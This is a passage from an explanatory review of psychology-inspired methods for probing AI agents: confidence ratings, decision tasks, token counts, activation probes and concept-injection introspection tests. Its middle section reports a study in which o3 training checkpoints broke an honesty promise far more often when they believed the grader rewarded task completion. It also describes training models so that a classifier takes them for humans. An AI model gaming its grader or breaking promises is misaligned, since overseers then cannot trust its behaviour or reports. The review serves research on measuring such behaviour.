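Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two options, so it doesn't suit open questions such as "Who wrote this?" Cacioli instead measured what share of the uncertainty about whether a model is right can be removed by knowing its answer probabilities. Four small open models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. An earlier version of the paper had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Any measure of confidence depends on marking the answers correctly, and Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering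 that the automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, often because they were inside longer sentences.

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet an invented currency, and 168 of their 170 largest bets were right. This shows that the size of a bet can indicate how likely it is to be right. But the models seem to have bet on other models' answers rather than their own, so the result isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

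### When models decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions. In the first round, it had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its answer probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times as large as that of question difficulty. GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

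The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o itself answered each question correctly in 20 attempts, so they did not control for how difficult an outside reader would judge the question to be. They also tested features computed from each question's text, and confidence outweighed those by a similar margin. But a capable reader might notice signs of difficulty that such features miss.

They then changed the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B to make it act more or less confident. It declined 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. The questions were the same at both settings, so something inside the model affected whether it declined. That internal signal could still be an estimate of how hard the question looks.

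Whether a model ever declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions. GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead told ten models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. The models almost never declined, even at a penalty of 100 points. On a very hard exam, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was about 51%, but at penalties of 10 points or more its choices matched the λ/(1 + λ) rule only 19% of the time. When the researchers applied the rule to its stated confidence, its average penalty-adjusted score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, which shows that the ratings contained useful information that the model did not act on.

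By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models accepted or declined work contracts fairly rationally given their estimates of success, though these were too high. An investigator who sees an agent go ahead therefore can't infer that it was confident unless she has checked that it declines when the stakes are high enough.

A model's stated confidence may predict what it will do better than whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer questions and rate their confidence, then to decide whether to show each answer to a user or withdraw it. In four models that did not reason in writing, verbal ratings such as "almost certain" scored between 0.53 and 0.65 at separating right from wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Answer probabilities scored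 0.62 to 0.80. The verbal ratings predicted withdrawal better than they predicted correctness, typically by 0.13.

Kumaran also removed the part of the ratings that overlapped with answer probabilities, and the remainder still predicted withdrawal but was barely related to correctness. This makes the rating more interesting for studying how an agent decides. But Kumaran did not use a second model to predict the withdrawals, and a question that merely looks obscure might both lower the rating and prompt the withdrawal.

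### Can another model judge as well?

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tried to remove the effect of apparent difficulty statistically. In his Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate whose past results it has seen. A model that can tell which questions it would get wrong should pass those to the teammate. Ackerman controlled for features such as topic and length and, for some models, for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation between being able to answer a question and keeping it was never above 0.3. Signs of difficulty often predicted the choice at least as well, even when they were misleading. For example, several models were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers to the teammate, although they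 were better than average at those.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict from an exam question alone whether it would answer correctly, and trained Qwen2.5 72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the input also included Llama's answer, Qwen's predictions were better than Llama's, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

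A model may have some self-knowledge even if another model predicts its correctness equally well, because both may find the same questions hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. On full sets of questions, its own activations generally gave no clear advantage. But pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of the questions. On the rest, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics.

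Choosing questions on which the models differ puts the outside model at a disadvantage, because any clue it takes from its own success is now misleading. That can't easily explain the whole result, since the same selection produced no advantage in mathematics. A model may well have some private information about whether it can recall a fact. But these probes read the activations directly, so the finding doesn't show that the model uses this information when asked how sure it is.

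People also rely on outward signs. Singh and colleagues note that people sometimes judge how well they have memorized something by how familiar it feels. Psychologists can limit such signs by using near-identical trials, but few studies of models have done this.

### Rating a whole run

Agents tend to be overconfident about long tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success before they started command-line tasks. Their estimates exceeded their real success rates by 13 percentage points (GLM-5.2) to 38 points (the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B). On a harder set of tasks, every model lowered its estimate, but not by enough. Agents can still be overconfident after doing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini predicted after finishing that it had succeeded 77% of the time, but its real success rate was 22%.

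These gaps measure calibration. An agent whose estimates are all 55 points too high could still rate its successful runs higher than its failures, and an investigator could use past results to correct the estimates. Poor sensitivity is harder to fix, because no adjustment to Agent A's ratings would reveal which invoices it got wrong.

Difficulty is easier to hold constant with agents than with people, who remember a question they have already answered. An investigator could run one task 100 times from the same starting state and ask for a confidence rating in a separate branch at the end of each run. Because the task description is the same every time, it can't explain why successful runs get higher ratings, if they do. The ratings might still reflect something in the transcript, such as an error message near the end, so a second copy of the model should rate the same transcripts as an outside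 reader.

This test needs a clear standard of success. When an agent chooses between two reasonable suppliers, there may be no right answer to score "80% sure" against. The investigator can still rerun the choice to see whether the agent picks the same supplier about 80% of the time, but that tests whether the rating predicts the agent's consistency, not whether the agent chose well.

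## Laboratory decision tasks and the steps before a choice

The probes described so far require the agent to report something, such as a reason, a fact about the task or a degree of confidence. In a laboratory decision task, the agent only has to choose. The researcher designs the task so that people who decide in different ways will make different choices, then infers from their choices how they decided.

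In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player repeatedly draws cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Two of the decks have bigger wins but lose money over time, while the other two have smaller wins but make money over time. Nobody tells the player which are which. Her score shows only how well she did, so to study how she chose, researchers calculate her win-stay rate (how often she returns to the same deck after a win) and her lose-shift rate (how often she changes decks after a loss).

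Suppose Ann and Ben both draw only from the good decks, C and D. In each deck, the first, second and fourth cards win $50, and the third and fifth lose $50. Ann stays with a deck until she loses money on it. Ben alternates between the two decks.

| | Draws in order | Score | Win-stay | Lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | C C C D D D C C D D | +$100 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Ben | C D C D C D C D C D | +$100 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |

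Ann and Ben draw the same ten cards and win the same amount. Both change decks after every loss, but Ben also changes after every win, so his changes don't depend on losing. To tell the two players apart, a researcher needs to know how often each changes decks after a loss and how often after a win.

Ann's choices fit a simple rule but might also fit a more complicated one, such as keeping a running average for each deck that gives most weight to the latest card. To find out which she uses, a researcher would need a situation where the two rules lead to different choices, such as a small loss from a deck that has just had several large wins.

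### Records of the search

A choice can often be explained in several ways, so researchers also record what people do before they choose. Mouselab, a computer program from the 1980s, shows a table of gambles with every cell covered. Each cell hides a payoff or a probability, which the person clicks to reveal, as *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) describes. The clicks show what the person considered, and their order shows whether she compared the gambles cue by cue or read them one at a time. Researchers used Mouselab to show that people adapt their strategy to the problem.

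A later version, Mouselab-MDP, covers planning. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024), people plan a spider's route through a maze and pay a fee for each location they inspect, which discourages idle clicking. Eye tracking similarly records what people inspect, but without hiding any information. Response times can indicate difficulty, because harder decisions generally take longer. In a secondary-task experiment, people work on a main problem and also press a button whenever they hear a tone. If they react more slowly during one part of the problem, that part is probably taking more of their attention.

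Records of where people look before a choice are informative because limited attention makes people look selectively. An agent with the whole table of options in its context has no gaze to track, so the experimenter has to hide the table and make the agent request each cell.

*AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) did this with 14 models, using a game that people had played in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. She can first uncover the value of individual prizes, typically for 2 points each, and her score is the value of her basket minus these fees.

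In some trials, the game offered a default basket, picked by a simple rule that favoured good ones. People accepted it 88% of the time, and four of the models always did. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points in these trials, compared with 175 for people, so no one could tell from the scores that some models accepted every default. The models also searched differently from people. GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely uncovered anything, while GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns.

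Stronger reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, accepted defaults about as often as people did. But GPT-5 accepted 99% of defaults when limited to minimal reasoning. A result found at one reasoning setting may therefore not hold when someone changes the setting to save money.

Many agents already log the files they open and the searches they run, which provides a similar record. This record is most useful for ruling things out. If the purchasing agent never opened Harlow's delivery record, it can't have relied on that file, unless the same facts appeared elsewhere in its context. If it did open the file, the investigator still has to rerun the agent to find out whether the contents affected its choice.

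### The Process Turing Test

Researchers have given language models decision tasks from psychology for several years. Binz and Schulz tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on a range of them in 2023, and a later benchmark, CogBench, scores models on ten measures of behaviour from cognitive experiments. *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, May 2026) compares people and agents on 30 tasks. It calls the comparison a Process Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's.

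The researchers analysed results from 97 people and 150 agent runs, 50 from each of three 2025 models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The tasks covered memory, perception, planning and decision-making, and included the Iowa Gambling Task, a version of Mouselab, and CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. For each task, the researchers recorded one score and several process measures, such as the win-stay rate.

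On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ significantly from people's. The researchers trained a classifier for each task to tell people from agents. On these 13 tasks, the classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.88 from the process measures and 0.55 from the scores. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent, so guessing gives 0.5.

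The gap between 0.88 and 0.55 exaggerates the advantage of the process measures. The researchers chose these 13 tasks because people and agents had similar scores on them, so a classifier that saw only scores was bound to do badly. On the other 17 tasks, the AUC was 0.87 with process measures and 0.80 with scores. The classifier also had several process measures for each task, but only one score. Still, an AUC of 0.88 on tasks with matching scores shows that people and agents did the tasks differently.

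It is less clear that the people and agents were deciding differently. On each trial, an agent received a screenshot and returned a command that software turned into a click, while people watched the screen continuously and moved a mouse. On the CAPTCHAs, people and agents were equally accurate but clicked the squares in different patterns. That difference could have more to do with the interface than with how they recognised a bus.

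People and agents also received different instructions. In one task, players could turn over tiles before judging which of two rows had the higher values. People read that they would lose points for each tile they turned over. The agents' prompt did not mention this penalty, though it may have been visible in the screenshot. In another task, players chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. People read that there were no right or wrong answers, while agents were instructed to reason about the trade-off. Either difference could affect the process measures.

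The tasks were also very short, with at most ten trials and less than a minute of work, while an agent at work may take hundreds of steps. Ten draws from the decks might include only five or six wins, too few to estimate a win-stay rate reliably from a single run. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably stands to gain from a reliable way to tell people from machines.

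### Training a model to look human

Rmus and colleagues also tested how easily a model could imitate the human patterns. On three tasks that they could present as text, they compared the agents with Centaur, a model that other researchers had trained on millions of human choices. They also trained open models of five sizes in two ways. The first taught a model to predict each choice a person made. The second also penalized the model whenever its process measures differed from the human average.

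The table shows each model's average distance from people on the process measures, in standard deviations, and the share of its runs that a classifier labeled as human.

| Model | Distance from people | Runs classified as human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.36 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.07 | 0% |
| Centaur | 0.44 | 44% |
| Open models trained on choices | 0.40 | 42% |
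| Open models trained on choices and process measures | 0.22 | 66% |

Training on the process measures worked best, but mainly for the measures and tasks used in training. On a different task, the classifier labeled 20% of these models' runs as human, compared with 17% for models trained only on choices. The smallest model came within 0.06 standard deviations of people on the measures it was trained on, but differed from them by 0.32 standard deviations on other measures from the same tasks.

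A developer can therefore train a model to have a human-like win-stay rate without making the way it decides human-like in general. This is a problem for construct validity because once a process measure becomes a training target, it may no longer be good evidence of the process psychologists use it to detect.

### Does predicting human choices show a human process?

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, made Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. They tested it on people whose data it had not seen, using this measure:

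negative log-likelihood = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the person's actual choice)

Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks 0.56. This means the models typically assigned probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%, respectively, to the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments in the comparison. It also beat a specialised model on a version of a familiar task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

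Critics accept that Centaur predicts choices well but doubt that it explains them. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works as people do because its behaviour matches theirs. On one learning task, they found that some general models given only information about the task's structure fitted human choices about as well as Centaur. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, describes Centaur as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

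The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for human limits in the model Centaur and did not find them. According to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven, and could produce "reaction times" of 1 millisecond. In their critique, *Centaur*, they argue that even a model without these flaws might offer no insight into how people think.

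Predicting someone's next choice is also easier than behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on most trials, because people mostly repeat their choices, but it would never switch if it played the game itself. When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it never switched. Ordinary Llama predicted people's choices less well but adapted better when the options changed.

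Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play alone, and found that it earned and explored about as much as people did on a task about exploring unfamiliar options. Namazova and colleagues used the same task and found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more turns left. The two teams calculated different statistics, which may explain the disagreement.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an order to always answer "J". Centaur then predicted human choices less well, but still better than the specialised models on all four tasks tested. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical patterns in the answers and does not really understand the instructions. That is probably true in part, but this test is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The text still included the person's earlier choices,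 which were not all "J", and a good predictor of the next choice should rely more on those choices than on an order the person evidently ignored.

Centaur may be useful even if it does not work like a person. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used its simulated choices to develop theories, and reports that such theories can generalise to people. The criticism matters more when someone fits a psychological model to an agent's choices. A good fit shows that the agent behaves as if it followed one strategy, but many others might fit equally well. As with Ann, the investigator needs a case where these strategies would lead to different choices.

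### Token counts instead of response times

A model's response time is a poor substitute for a person's. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) found that it was almost proportional to the number of tokens (word fragments) the model writes. It also depends on the hardware, so de Varda and colleagues counted reasoning tokens instead, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. They gave people and reasoning models seven kinds of problem, and the models wrote more tokens on the problems that took people longer.

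*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the correlations from that study as 0.57 on average within one kind of problem and 0.97 between kinds. The second figure is based on only seven averages, so it is less impressive than it looks.

Some of the match may come from problem length, since longer problems take people longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and several models to choose the better explanation for a pair of events, such as why a performer at a fair "had to make it seem like part of the act". After controlling for length, the correlations between token counts and people's times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models, so token counts accounted for at most about 30% of the variation in people's times.

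When Arthur ran one of these models 25 times at a higher temperature and averaged the counts, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single run can be misleading. The match may also fail for other kinds of material. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), a study of invented words, only one model in one experiment reliably wrote more about the words people disagreed on.

Even a strong correlation would not show that a model solves problems as people do. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that two systems that work differently can both put more effort into harder problems. Vankov and colleagues, whose criticism Hu and Wang discuss, suspect that the models have simply learned to be wordy, because the models write at length even about "2 + 2". Hu and Wang reply with arithmetic problems that differ in one respect, such as whether the solver has to carry a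 digit. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons.

Training can also affect how closely a model's token counts track human times. Hu and Wang cite earlier work on smaller models that learned to reason by copying the text of larger ones. These models still wrote long reasoning, but the average correlation between token counts and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The same token count can therefore mean different things in two models.

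It is therefore safer to compare an agent with itself across conditions. In Cherep's game, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when the game offered a default, perhaps because the model was evaluating the offer. With the purchasing agent, the investigator could check whether it writes less when Harlow's delivery record is missing. But it might write less only because it has less to discuss, so she should replace the record with an irrelevant one of the same length.

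Token counts also miss any work the model does without writing. When a model decides without written reasoning, the investigator can look at how close together its probabilities for the options are. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that the models' probabilities for the possible answers were closer together on problems people answered slowly. However, many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

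Secondary tasks transfer even less well. They work on people because two tasks compete for attention at once. A model can write out one task and then the other, and nothing can interrupt it while it calculates a token. The nearest equivalent might be to forbid written reasoning, ask for the answers to two problems together, and see whether accuracy falls. Even then, accuracy may fall because the model confused the two problems, not because it ran out of capacity.

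### Famous tasks in unfamiliar versions

An agent may also recognise a classic task. In the version of the Iowa Gambling Task that Rmus and colleagues used, C and D were the better decks, as they are in textbooks. An agent that had read about the task could draw from C on the first turn, before learning anything from the cards. This might help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.32 standard deviations from people on this task but only 0.48 on a card-sorting task. The researchers did not test that explanation.

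Making A and B the better decks would be an easy way to test whether an agent relies on textbook descriptions of the task. An agent that learns from the cards should do as well as before. One that relies on the textbook would start with C and D and lose money until it noticed the change.

Binz and Schulz found in 2023 that small changes to a familiar problem could make GPT-3 perform much worse, as one would expect if it had memorised the original. But a model could also do worse because the altered problem is harder. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* compares logic problems that have the same structure but different content. Both people and models reasoned better when the content was believable. A drop in a model's accuracy is therefore stronger evidence of memorisation if people find both versions equally easy.

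Arthur, by contrast, sees evidence against memorisation in his results. His puzzles came from a public collection, but the models made many mistakes on them and tended to fail where people did. This does count against wholesale memorisation. However, people scored only 48% on the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, which is no better than guessing between two options. Some of those puzzles may have had a doubtful official answer, in which case we can learn little from the shared "mistakes" about how anyone reasoned.

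Small differences in presentation can matter even when the agent doesn't recognise the task. In one part of Cherep's game, the program suggested a randomly chosen basket either before or after the player's first choice. The timing didn't affect the basket's value, but people accepted 35% of the early suggestions and 25% of the late ones. OpenAI's o3 Mini accepted the early ones more often than people did, but only 7% of the late ones. Someone who tested only one timing would have concluded that the model was either more suggestible than people or less.

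Results from one model may also not hold for the next. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) found that the human-like biases seen in earlier models had disappeared in ChatGPT. Investigators should therefore repeat the task on the exact model they are studying, with new names, numbers, stories and option orders, and rely only on patterns that appear across the versions.

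### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

New wording does not help if the agent realises it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to reduce this problem that would be impossible with people. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks will earn a high score from the automated grader. The two usually lead to the same actions, so ordinary behaviour can't show which one the model is aiming for.

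The researchers trained the model to believe that the grader wanted something different, using thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. If they had told it this in a prompt, it might not have believed them, or it might have recognised a test and given the answer it thought they were looking for.

Suppose one copy of a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in computer code and that users prefer single ones. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers compare how often they use double quotation marks:

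gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. For their main comparisons, the researchers converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further in that direction.

The documents describe what the grader and the users prefer, but not how AI models behave, so the model can't copy behaviour it has read about. The two preferences also have to conflict, because when the researchers changed only one party's preference in early trials, models assumed the others would agree. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style of code. It reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style.

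To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

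| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. This result does not show how the released o3 behaves, because that model had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the kinds of programming tasks they tested.

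An investigator could use the same design to study other motives. Suppose the purchasing agent avoids late suppliers, and she wants to know whether it does so because the company cares about delays or because it expects an auditor to check. She could train one copy to believe that the company cares most about delays and the auditor about price, and another to believe the reverse. She would need to be able to train the model, and the training may change more than the intended belief, so she would also need to check that both copies still handle unrelated purchases as the original does.

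## Measurements inside the model

Højmark and colleagues changed what two copies of a model believed, but they still had to infer its motives from its choices. Anyone with the model's weights can also measure the activations that lead to a choice. The nearest equivalents in people are brain imaging and bodily measurements such as pupil size or heart rate.

Such recordings are easy to over-interpret. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too, so an active amygdala does not prove that someone is afraid. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental process from brain activity. Many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until researchers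 found that greater effort activates the same region without any conflict, according to *When fixing problems kills personal development*. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* makes a similar criticism of research on moral judgement.

A reverse inference is much stronger when the brain region is rarely active in other tasks. Suppose a quarter of tasks involve fear, and a region is active in 80% of those and 40% of the rest. Activity in the region then raises the probability that a task involves fear only from 25% to 40%. If the region were active in just 2% of the other tasks, the probability would rise to 93%. A single experiment on fear can't measure how often the region is active across other tasks, which is why *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* combines studies of many different tasks.

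Language models remove some of these difficulties. A brain scanner measures regions that each contain vast numbers of cells, whereas a researcher can read every activation in a model exactly, at every word fragment and in every layer (stage of calculation). She can also change any activation and let the rest of the calculation continue. But reverse inference is still a risk, because a pattern that appears whenever an agent deceives someone might also appear when it writes fiction.

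### Reading a property from the activations

An activation probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property. Suppose she wants to know whether the purchasing agent has registered Harlow's late deliveries. She records its activations just before many decisions, half of them with late deliveries in the file, and trains the activation probe to tell the two halves apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability with the logistic function:

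p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b))

Each h is an activation, each w is a weight learned in training, and b is a constant. With activations of 2, −1 and 3, weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.4, and a constant of −0.2, the total is 1.0 and the probability is 73%. Real activation probes often use thousands of activations.

With that many weights, an activation probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading something the model has worked out. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained activation probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained the same kinds of activation probe on those labels. The only way to get the random labels right was to memorise them.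 The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Activation probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network is very slightly more accurate, but its score is weaker evidence about ELMo because it can learn almost any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer appears to hold some information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may simply make individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe memorise their labels.

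*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that activation probes need controls but objects to using random labels. Each word's random label never changes, so the control is a simple look-up task. It doesn't resemble language, since an English word like "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a standard check, but the control should suit the material.

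*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses activation probes to predict whether activations copied from a model's written reasoning will help it answer without writing out its reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. To check for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The original probes' AUC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

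If agents usually give up late in a run, an activation probe for whether an agent is about to give up may only be detecting how many steps the agent has taken. Shuffling the labels among states from the same step would reveal this, because the probe would score about as well as before.

### Information the model does not use

Even a highly selective activation probe shows only that the information is present. For example, a probe may easily read the city where Harlow is based from the purchasing agent's activations, because the file mentions it, even if the city doesn't affect the agent's choice.

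To find out whether the agent uses the information, the investigator has to change the activations. She can remove a pattern (ablation), add one (steering), or replace some activations with those from another run (patching). For example, she could leave Harlow's late deliveries in the file but, just before the agent chooses, patch in activations from a branch where the deliveries were on time. If the agent then chooses Harlow more often, the patched activations affected its choice.

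She also needs a comparison, because any large disturbance might change what the agent does. She could make a change of the same size in a random direction, or patch in activations from a branch that differs in something irrelevant, such as Harlow's phone number.

### Injected concepts

Changing the activations can also test self-reports, because a researcher who puts a known state into a model knows what an accurate report would be. Lindsey calls his version of this concept injection. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", he asked a model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activations, and subtracted the average activations for other words. This gave him a vector, or list of numbers, which he added to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought:

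h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original set of activations, v is the vector and α is the strength of the injection. The prompt included a warning that an injection might occur. A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly.

Unsurprisingly, adding a pattern for bread makes a model write "bread", but the pattern has no obvious connection to the statement that someone has injected a thought.

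Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Weak injections often had no effect, while strong ones dominated the response. In one failure, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

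The model also did much worse without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had detected the injection. That question is closer to what an investigator could ask, since investigators seldom know what to warn the agent about.

Another possible explanation is that an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey checked this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers from Opus 4.1. But *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and found a general shift towards yes that undermined the test. Researchers therefore need to repeat this control for each model.

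### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent responses and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama.

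The wrong answers were very repetitive. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the real concept was. Both models tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant things, rather than the related concepts that partial access to the real one should have produced, such as "river" for "ocean".

Two further experiments separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began its response, it detected injections about as often but named the right concept much less often, especially when the injection was in a later layer. Correct names also came later in the response than wrong ones. Qwen seems to have detected something unusual and then guessed what it was, with the continuing injection sometimes pushing it towards the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people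 may know that something affected them but invent an explanation of what it was.

Their controls also weaken the detection result. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as one into itself. Even at one of the better settings, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injections into itself more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models have some ability to introspect, but the raw detection rate overstates that ability.

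Singh and colleagues added misleading prompts to the experiment, such as a statement that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to bring it up in every response. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one and 48.5% of trials with a misleading prompt. It never reported an injection when there was neither an injection nor a misleading prompt.

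The researchers then added "misleading prompt" as a third answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of their two wordings.

| What the researchers did | Model reported nothing | Model reported an injection | Model reported a misleading prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Misleading prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

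The model's reports depended partly on the actual cause, since it reported an injection more than twice as often when there was one as when there was a misleading prompt. But when there was an injection, it attributed the disturbance to the prompt almost as often as it reported the injection. An investigator could not rely on such reports to identify the source of a disturbance.

### The parts that produce the report

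Researchers can look inside the model to see how an injection leads to a report. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They found that an injection suppresses components that normally favour the answer "No". When they restored these components to their normal values, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. The 200 components that most strongly favoured "Yes" looked just as important, but removing them made no meaningful difference, so an investigator who had only read the activations could easily have picked the wrong components.

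The same team found that models may detect more than they report. Removing the internal pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the activations in every trial raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. Before the later stages of its training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The later stages of training can therefore determine whether a model's reports are informative.

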